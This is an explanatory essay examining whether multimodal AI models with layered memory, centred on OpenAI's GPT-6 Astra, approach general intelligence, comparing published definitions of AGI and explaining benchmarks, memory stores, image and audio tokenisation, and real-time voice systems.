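# Have multimodal AI models with layered memory almost reached general intelligence?

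## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of what a person can, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one job. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that in the 1990s the term was championed by a small group of researchers whom much of their field thought eccentric. He also distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, which people now tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce their own, were general but barely articulate. Definitions of AGI differ on how much breadth and skill they require, and on how quickly the system must learn.

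In September 2026 two well-known executives said that AGI was here. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He also told reporters, more tentatively, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He had once expected a single big moment and now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He guessed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, that the model to cross most people's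 threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next, which is a claim about a period more than about a product.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without the hedge. "AGI has arrived", he wrote on X, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His statement could still be true, but it isn't independent evidence because he has a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

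Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he left that definition out of the September post, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. An analyst she interviewed called such a company hypothetical until somebody sees one. At the briefing, Brockman described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The Next Web attributes to him OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but does not quote him invoking it.

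OpenAI already had a more testable definition of AGI in its charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) cites in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The company also has its own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported test scores and made no claim to AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

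### The argument in five steps

So the September statements offer a verdict without the reasoning behind it. Anyone who wants to check the verdict has to supply the reasoning, and the most promising version starts from what the newest systems can do:

1. One system perceives through several senses in real time.
2. It reasons at or above human level.
3. It keeps and uses information beyond its context window, the limited amount of material it can work with at one time.
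4. These abilities together make up most of general intelligence.
5. So such systems are almost there.

The first three premises are empirical, so experiments can test them. Premise 4 is about definitions, and no experiment can establish it, because two people may agree on every test score and still disagree about what "general intelligence" covers. The fifth line is the conclusion, which depends on all four premises.

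Brockman relied mostly on computer use, which bears on premise 1. Astra uses a computer as a person does, through the pixels on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Franzen describes a video in which OpenAI employees, using only their voices, had it turn a yellow circle into a rocket ship and then into a 3D game. That involves sight and hearing of a sort. But Forlini called the interaction in the company's video staged, and a computer screen changes mostly in response to its user, while a street or a kitchen changes on its own. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. This is good evidence that Astra can do useful work, but very little evidence about whether it can keep up with a live scene.

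The problem with premise 2 is the phrase "human level". Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems far beyond most people, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. An average of the two scores would not describe any person's ability. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He gave no example, so this is a prediction rather than a finding, but it illustrates why the phrase is a problem. A system can beat specialists at their own work and still fail at something any child can do.

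The words "one system" in premise 1 also matter more than they seem to. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a formal version that could be checked. The AGI Society rightly concludes that abilities spread across several AI systems do not thereby belong to any one of them. The same caution applies to an argument that combines the vision of one product, the mathematics of a second and the memory of a laboratory prototype.

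Whether "almost" is accurate depends on what the systems still lack. The word is fair if they lack only a few points on tests they nearly pass. But if they lack an ability on which the others depend, such as learning a new job and staying good at it, a long list of things they can already do is weak evidence of how close they are to general intelligence.

### The basic terms

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each weight has a small effect on its own, and together they determine the model's output. The phone keyboard that suggests the next word contains a small model.

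Training sets the weights. To train a language model, software gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and the software adjusts the weights based on a score for the result. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips (GPUs) to train Astra. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so what a customer tells the model doesn't change them.

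Before a model processes any input, software cuts it into tokens, which may be pieces of words, patches of an image or slices of sound. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". English prose has about four tokens for every three words, so a 90,000-word novel is around 120,000 tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, so feeding in the novel costs about $1.20.

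The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can work with at one time. The instructions, the documents and the model's own earlier replies all have to fit in it, and when it is full, something has to be removed. OpenAI tested Astra on inputs of up to a million tokens, or about eight such novels. Months of office work or a day of continuous video would still exceed that.

A multimodal model takes in, and sometimes produces, several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. For example, if someone points a phone at an open fridge and asks aloud what to cook, the same model handles both the picture and the question.

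The harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The model itself only produces tokens. When Astra books a tennis court in OpenAI's launch demonstration, the model produces an instruction to click at a certain spot, and the harness performs the click and sends back a picture of the new screen. Harnesses matter for the AGI question because they change scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on small puzzle games that come without instructions. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI switched on two settings in its own harness, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condensed long histories. Astra's two published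 ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from running the same weights in two different harnesses.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In a driving test, for example, the examiner uses a few manoeuvres to infer how well the candidate drives in general. That inference fails if the candidate has rehearsed the exact route, and passing does not show that the candidate can fly a plane. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the second point about Astra, telling Information Age that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

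A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test, but "people" can mean quite different groups. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a series of visual puzzle tests, gives two examples. Two people took the private tasks of the first test, ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97% and 98%; between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. The 100% baseline is the group's combined score, so any individual tester may have scored much lower. The newer ARC-AGI-3 uses the median tester as its baseline and counts how many actions a player needs, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Above the human baseline" can therefore mean better than a typical member of the public or better than a whole panel, and headlines rarely specify which.

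### Learning in layers

Layered learning means keeping information at several levels that change at different speeds. A restaurant cook, for example, briefly remembers the orders called out a minute ago and keeps notes about tonight's menu above the stove. The cook takes about a week to get a feel for a new oven, and relies on skills that took years to learn and change slowly. An AI system can have similar levels.

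| Store | When it changes | What becomes of its contents | Where it exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | With every token | They go when the window fills or the session ends, unless something saves them | All deployed language models |
| Stored notes | During a task or between tasks | They stay in files that the model can reread or search | Many deployed products |
| Fast-changing weights | While the system is in use | They alter the model itself, for a while or for good | Mostly research prototypes |
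| Slow-changing weights | When the developer trains the model again | They hold its general knowledge and skills | All deployed models, fixed during use |

Deployed products rely on the first two rows and keep the fourth fixed. In Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, for example, older models used compaction when a long session filled the context window. They summarised the work so far and carried on from the summary. Each round could lose details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. With Astra, OpenAI added notes that carry over from one window to the next and a way to search earlier windows for things the notes missed. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. The model's weights still do not change during a job.

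The third row covers research prototypes. Nested Learning, an approach from Google researchers, updates different parts of a network at different rates, so that some weights can absorb new material during use. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Premise 3 therefore describes products that people can buy today only if notes count as keeping and using information. If the model itself has to change, the premise describes experiments, and the success of products that use notes is no evidence for it.

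When an interviewer at Stratechery asked whether writing things down was the end state or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously, Brockman called it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad. He thinks the important thing is that the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he said that scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far" towards that. His position is reasonable as long as the two kinds of memory produce the same behaviour, which needs testing. A note can easily hold a fact or a procedure, but it is harder to see how it could hold a skill like following an unfamiliar accent.

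Brockman also described something that complicates his case. Over the year, OpenAI's staff had carefully written instructions to show their models how to do things at the company, and with Astra a number of these now made performance worse. He took this as a sign that Astra generalises better than its predecessors, and he may be right. But it also means that the slow layer had changed while the instructions had not, leaving some of them out of date.

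## Which definitions of general intelligence do today's systems meet?

Whether perceiving, reasoning and remembering make up most of general intelligence (premise 4) depends on the definition. Published definitions range from one that language models met in 2023 to one that no human could meet. The two people who proposed the most generous definition considered it already met when they published it, so sceptics who say that today's systems fail even the most generous definitions are wrong.

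### Breadth alone

Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that a system is generally intelligent if it can do a wide variety of tasks without explicit training on each one. They counted five kinds of breadth: topics, tasks, kinds of data, languages and "instructability", the ability to learn a new task from instructions. For example, a user can explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and ask for more, even though no engineer planned for that request. A narrow system can do only the tasks its designers chose in advance, however many they chose.

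They conceded that the models of the day invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Astra, which works with pictures, speech and a whole desktop, meets this definition of general intelligence more easily than those earlier models.

They wrote that the models perform competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that someone can pose and answer the task in ordinary language and measure the result. These conditions make the definition narrower than it looks, because they exclude cooking a meal and most of what happens in the first six months of a new job.

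Agüera y Arcas has since given a reason why language in particular should produce such breadth. Musser reports that he calls language an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase echoes computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if a method for solving it could also be used to solve all the others. His argument is roughly that a language model learns only to predict the next word, but people write about everything, so good predictions require knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A model has to add, for example, to continue "the train left at 9.40 and took two hours, so it arrived at". A model that masters language therefore acquires a much wider ability, and users can ask it for an open-ended range of things. Where it is weak, it can use other programs.

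One objection is that human language doesn't work like this, since people who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this about people but replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. That reply seems adequate, because his claim is about how these models acquired their abilities, which need not be how people acquire theirs. A more serious problem is that text contains only what people wrote down, and they rarely describe how they judge the distance of an approaching car. Predicting text also doesn't require a model to retain new information after training. The argument explains well why language models have broad abilities, but it doesn't establish how well they do any particular task.

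### Judging by results

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious claim in the journal Nature that February, answering yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy site Daily Nous, they began from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

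Taken literally, that is a far higher standard than breadth alone, but the evidence Chen and his colleagues accept makes it easier to meet. In the university's own account, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle one covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and his colleagues hold that current models reach the lower two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than this. The evidence for the lowest tier includes a 2025 Turing test by other researchers at the university, in which judges conversed by text and guessed who was human. The judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often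 than they did the actual humans.

Several replies deny that results can settle whether a system is generally intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, pointed out that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it is reasonable to consider how a system was made as well as what it produces. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argues that we have no explanation for clever human behaviour other than intelligence, whereas token prediction is enough to explain what a language model does. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

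Vannacci's standard is too strong because any machine that engineers fully understood would fail it, no matter what the machine could do. Saying that a model predicts tokens describes its output but doesn't explain how it gets an olympiad problem right. Leon Bergen, one of the four, says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Maudlin's point is sounder, but it concerns whether a system is really intelligent, and we can set that question aside when asking whether a system has the breadth of ability that people have. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already drawn this distinction in 2023, in reply to critics who say that a system must be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. They argued that if a test is not enough, one should improve the test.

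Two objections are stronger because they accept the four's own terms. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that the four define AGI by what humans can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics mention human tasks that involve a body. These positions are inconsistent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because a system could be generally intelligent, as a disembodied alien on the radio might be, and still be unable to do much of what people do.

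In the longest reply, by contrast, the evidence is more open to challenge than the logic. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of flexibility in the real world. In an experiment they describe, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. This is a useful finding because knowing when one doesn't know is a real ability. But they also attribute AI's successes on open mathematical problems to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, a claim that is much harder to defend now that an OpenAI model has produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

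Current systems pass the tests that the Nature comment relies on, but nobody has shown that they meet the definition it starts from. That definition requires them to do "almost all" tasks, and a list of successes doesn't show how they perform on tasks that aren't on it.

### Adding a standard of skill

If breadth alone is too easy a test, the natural fix is to specify how well a system must do each task. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) did this with a grid of breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general, where "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. They argue, against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't yet general enough.

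| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Example of a narrow system | Definition of AGI that they match to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Breadth alone |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | What people can typically do |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly's spelling and grammar checker | None |
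| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | Most economically valuable work |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; they call this superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" compares systems with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a general level, a system must perform at that level on most tasks, so brilliance in one field cannot make up for weakness in many others. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level on this stricter scheme. Those models reached the next level, Competent, at short essays and simple programs, but not at most tasks.

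Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written some months before Astra, notes that a 2025 update of the grid still placed no system at Competent AGI. Todd defends the comparison with skilled adults because employers don't hire people at random. He listed tasks that models still did worse than almost all humans, including managing projects of more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, judging their own confidence, and learning from experience that no longer fits in the context window. Part of that list is out of date, though the item about learning still applies. Astra navigates websites and desktops well, and Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, describes it working alone for days on jobs that span several trades.

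We can't place Astra precisely on the grid because Morris and colleagues deliberately supplied no set of tasks. They also hesitated to specify what share of tasks a system must pass, guessing only that it would be very high and probably below 100%. Careful people could therefore disagree about whether Astra has reached the level of the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks. There is less room to disagree about its ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for generality because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance.

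### What people can typically do

Shane Legg, who also worked on the grid, has a simpler standard. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do at least the mental tasks an ordinary person can usually do. He draws the line there because a lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect anyone to manage, and a higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.

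Legg also proposes a test for minimal AGI. Testers would give the system perhaps thousands of tasks for which they know typical human performance, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would get a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do but the system can't. If they found none, he would consider the matter settled for most practical purposes.

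This is the loosest definition that today's systems still don't meet. The ordering is debatable because Morris and colleagues place Legg's idea at their Competent level. His standard is easier to meet because it compares systems with ordinary people instead of skilled ones, but harder because it allows no failures. Today's systems meet neither standard because of their limits in learning.

In December 2025 Legg named two main weaknesses, visual reasoning and continual learning. A model might fail to recognise that a blue car in an image is bigger than a red one but further away, or miscount the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Continual learning is the ability to acquire new skills over an extended period. Legg gave the example of a new employee, who isn't expected to know everything on arrival but has to learn the job over time. He thought neither weakness was fundamental, and guessed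 that minimal AGI was about two years away. He thought developers could improve visual reasoning by collecting more data of the right kind, but that continual learning might need new machinery, such as a store for recent experiences and a process that gradually trains them back into the model.

That difference makes learning the better candidate for the ability that blocks minimal AGI. Visual reasoning can improve with each new model, and some of Legg's examples may already be out of date. But a deployed model's weights stay fixed, so an improvement in the next model is not something the current one learned. For example, Huxiu's essay reports that Astra invented its own notation in unfamiliar games and was more efficient than the median human player. Astra discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in other tasks, whereas a person would normally remember a notation they had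 found useful.

This verdict is tentative for two reasons. Nobody has published results of Legg's test for Astra, so "unmet" is inferred from a known weakness rather than a failed test. And if Brockman is right that notes can substitute for changing weights, better note-taking might fix much of that weakness.

Ben Goertzel, who was among the first to promote the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This may count against full AGI, but it doesn't count against minimal AGI, which only requires a system to do what people can do.

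### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar in three ways: systems must be "highly autonomous", they must outperform people instead of matching them, and they must do so at most economically valuable work. The Nature comment does not require autonomy. It compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi and argues that a system that answers only when asked can still be intelligent.

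This definition is attractive because it depends on something measurable rather than on how a system works. Todd restates it as a hiring test, which AI would pass if employers preferred it to a person for almost any job. In early 2026 he thought AI clearly did not pass, and Astra's score of under half on AutomationBench gives no reason to think that has changed. Morris and colleagues equate the charter's definition with their 99th percentile, which is perhaps too strict, since a system could outperform most workers without reaching the top 1%.

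It is also unclear what counts as work. If plumbing and nursing count, AGI would require robots that can do them. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that "economically valuable" is itself a value judgement, because it depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If she is right, an AI system could move further from AGI without changing, just because a government raised carers' pay.

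Making money is an even worse guide to general intelligence when it is the only test. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million. On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg objected that a trading program might pass this test but be unable to do anything else, and that many people would fail it.

### Learning quickly, and from little

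François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. By this definition, a chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled but hardly intelligent. Morris and colleagues cite him when they make learning new skills a requirement for generality.

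Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns but sets no pass mark, so a system can't meet or fail it. It is also hard to rank as looser or stricter than other definitions, because a quick learner may still know very little. How well today's systems do depends on whether their training is counted. According to the AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, so it learns efficiently within a game. But it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition counts that experience too.

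Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, gives efficiency a lot of weight. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. He wants a system that is more compact than us, has read far less, and learns and reasons much better. No current system comes close, and no person meets this standard either, because it requires surpassing people. Such a system is worth building, but the standard makes little sense as a threshold for human-like breadth.

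Chen and colleagues reject learning efficiency as a criterion. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, which both masters have already learned, but the argument is much less convincing for a general system, whose users will keep bringing it tasks it wasn't trained for. If both masters took up an unfamiliar game, we would expect the faster learner to play it better.

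### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. In 2023 Legg wrote on Twitter that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass, and he took this as a sign of progress. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspected other motives too, including attachment to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special and fear of the economic consequences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied in *no virginia agi is not imminent* that Legg had changed the definition, and compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. In 2022 Marcus had defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond a human's. He considered merely beating untrained people at most tasks a large retreat from that standard. He and his two co-authors later made the same accusation against people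 who define AGI by benchmarks or economic output.

The charge is weak against Legg. Morris and colleagues trace his standard, being able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, back to 2008, and he used almost the same words on the Dwarkesh Podcast and again in 2025. Marcus insisted in the same post that any AGI worth the name would do long multiplication as reliably as a calculator. People often get it wrong, so on this point at least he was asking for more than human reliability.

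AGI has never had an agreed definition, so its history doesn't favour either side. According to Huxiu's essay, Legg suggested the name in the early 2000s for a book about machines with broad abilities, after the group had considered and dropped "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence". Legg says he meant it as the name of a field of study, and that the term needed a definition only when people began asking when AGI would arrive. Some years later the group learned that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997. Gubrud's definition mentions systems that rival the human brain, but also systems usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. An economic reading of AGI is therefore as old as the term, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues are wrong to treat it as a recent dilution.

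The accusation fits OpenAI better. Its charter has a testable definition of AGI, and a large contract once depended on AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported that, under terms agreed in October 2025, Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology first in products lasted until OpenAI declared AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have had to verify the declaration. The companies had dropped that condition by the time Astra came out, which Brockman confirmed to reporters, according to Siegler, so OpenAI can now announce an "AGI era" without having to convince a panel.

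Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived doesn't show that it hasn't. Huxiu's essay argues that it does, because actually reaching AGI would end the dispute. But by the loosest definition, AI reached AGI in 2023, and the dispute has continued.

Progress has been uneven on the five tasks Marcus listed alongside his definition. Ordinary people can follow a film, understand a novel and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but they can't write a 10,000-line program without bugs or translate mathematical proofs from prose into symbolic form. Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof this way. The cooking task requires a robot, and Morris and colleagues would take it off the list because they think physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI.

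## How does one model take in images, sound and live video?

To follow a film, one of the tasks on Marcus's list, a model has to handle pictures and sound as well as words. Developers can extend a language model to do this because it calculates with vectors, which are lists of perhaps several thousand numbers. Software turns each text token into a vector, and pictures and sound can go into the same sequence once software has turned them into vectors of the same length.

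### From pixels to tokens

Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of a dog, 448 pixels wide and 448 high. The figures in this example are illustrative, but real models use similar ones. Software cuts the photograph into square patches, 14 pixels on each side. Since 448 ÷ 14 = 32, there are 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. Each patch contains 196 pixels, and each pixel is three numbers for its red, green and blue, so a patch starts out as a list of 588 numbers.

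An encoder, a neural network that specialises in one kind of data, then turns each patch into a vector. It takes the other patches into account, because a patch of brown fur could belong to a dog or a coat, and the surroundings usually show which. To save space, many models then merge the vectors for each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 256 vectors. This loses some detail, because each vector now covers 28 by 28 pixels and may have to represent several small letters.

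A projection converts these vectors into the form the language model uses by multiplying each one by a matrix, a grid of weights learned in training. If the encoder's vectors have 1,000 numbers and the language model's have 4,000, the matrix *W* has 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so multiplying it by an encoder vector *v* gives a vector *Wv* with 4,000 numbers. The software places the 256 resulting vectors in the prompt beside the tokens of the user's question. The model then applies attention to the whole sequence, which adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. The vector for "dog" in the question can therefore include information from the patches that show the dog.

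Sound goes through the same steps. Software cuts a recording into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. An encoder and a projection then turn the measurements into vectors. According to CloudInsight's *Gemma 4 Multimodal Applications*, two models in Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, use 25 audio tokens a second, so each token covers 40 milliseconds. Unlike a transcript, these tokens can preserve a speaker's tone or the sound of a smoke alarm in the background.

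A model processes video mostly by repeating what it does with still images. Google's first report on its Gemini models, republished by HackerNoon, describes encoding a video as a sequence of frames, as does Google's Gemma 4 page on Hugging Face. CloudInsight gives Gemma 4's rate as one frame a second. The model misses whatever happens between frames. If a glass is in someone's hand in one frame and in pieces on the floor in the next, the model can infer that it fell but has no record of the fall.

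With the illustrative figures, one frame a second uses 256 tokens and sound uses another 25, for a total of 281 tokens a second. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens fills in about 59 minutes. Pictures take up more than nine tenths of the space, and sound alone would take about 11 hours to fill the window. Two frames a second would give a better chance of catching the falling glass, but would fill the window in 31 minutes. An eight-hour shift at one frame a second comes to about 8.1 million tokens, so a system processing the whole shift would have to discard or compress most of the input. Actual limits can be far lower. Gemma 4, for example, handles up to 60 seconds of video and 30 seconds of audio.

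### Encoders added later, or training on everything together

The cheapest way to build a multimodal model is to attach an encoder to a finished language model. Developers keep the language model's weights fixed, or "frozen", and train the projection on, for example, captioned photographs, until the photograph's vectors lead the model to produce the right caption. Freeze-Omni, an open speech model, is named after this approach. The language model keeps all its old skills, but it learned them from text. An encoder trained to match pictures with captions may also discard details a later question depends on, such as exactly where two lines cross.

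Google instead trained Gemini on a mix of text, images, sound and video, making it "multimodal from the beginning", as its first report puts it. Training corrects prediction errors by adjusting weights that handle all four. In principle, the model can then learn connections that captions rarely mention, such as the sound a door makes as it closes. The first Gemini models could also produce images by choosing image tokens from a fixed list, as they would choose words. A decoder then turned the tokens into pixels.

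It is hard to tell how much the joint approach helps, because models with and without it usually also differ in size and training data. For example, Freeze-Omni does badly in recent conversation tests, but its language model is also small and dates from 2024.

### What the models called AGI accept and produce

A model that accepts many kinds of data may still produce only one.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
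|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | Text |
| GPT-Live-1 | Speech | Speech |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Text, images, sound, video | Text |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, sound, video | Video with sound |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Text, images, sound, video | Text or speech |

Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang had in mind, handles one of the narrowest ranges of media in the table. OpenAI's developer documentation lists both audio and video as "Not supported" for it. Astra can request a picture through an image-generation tool, but its own output is text. In the launch video, employees controlled Astra by voice, but another model had presumably turned their speech into text first.

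Google's models have a wider range. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists all four kinds of input but only text as output, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a model that takes the same inputs and produces video. Google also offers developers separate models for live voice, transcription, images, music and robotics. Its strongest models are in the Gemini 4 family, and Google Cloud's *Google models* describes some of them as good at multimodal understanding, but Google's live voice models are from the older 3.8 series. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni comes closest to a single model for everything because it can also answer in real-time speech, though WaveSpeedAI's *Qwen3.5-Omni vs GPT-4o vs Gemini 2.5 Pro* explains that it too has separate components for reasoning and speaking.

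### Why fast conversation conflicts with long reasoning

A model has to reply much faster in conversation than when someone uploads a recording. People often start speaking slightly before the other person has finished, by a median of 151 milliseconds in one set of human conversations.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) compares three designs the company has used for voice. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. Each step added delay, and the transcript left out the speaker's tone. Advanced Voice Mode replaced the cascade with a single model that processed sound directly, but it still worked in turns. A small program called a turn detector treated silence as a sign that the user had finished. The model cut people off mid-thought if the detector triggered too early, and the conversation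 dragged if it triggered too late.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Sound streams in and out continuously, and many times a second the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stop mid-sentence when the user objects.

This leaves little time for reasoning, which models do at length by producing intermediate tokens before they answer. If a hard question needed 3,000 of these tokens and the model produced 100 a second, for example, the user would wait 30 seconds in silence. OpenAI addresses this by using two models. GPT-Live keeps the conversation going and passes hard questions to a slower model in the background, initially GPT-5.5. Since September, developers have also been able to pair GPT-Live with Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural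 voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Google offers developers a similar choice between a live model that answers "without reasoning delays" and another for conversations that need more reasoning in the background.

Coordinating the voice model with a background model takes considerable engineering. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that OpenAI starts the background model when the call begins and gives it the opening context, so that it is ready for the first hard question. If a long call outgrows the voice model's context window, the system condenses the conversation through compaction, as Codex did with older models, but it loads the result into a second copy of the voice model while the first keeps talking. It then switches to the second copy, and the user shouldn't notice the change. Uberti and Malkani admit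 that the voice model can't make up for a background model that takes too long.

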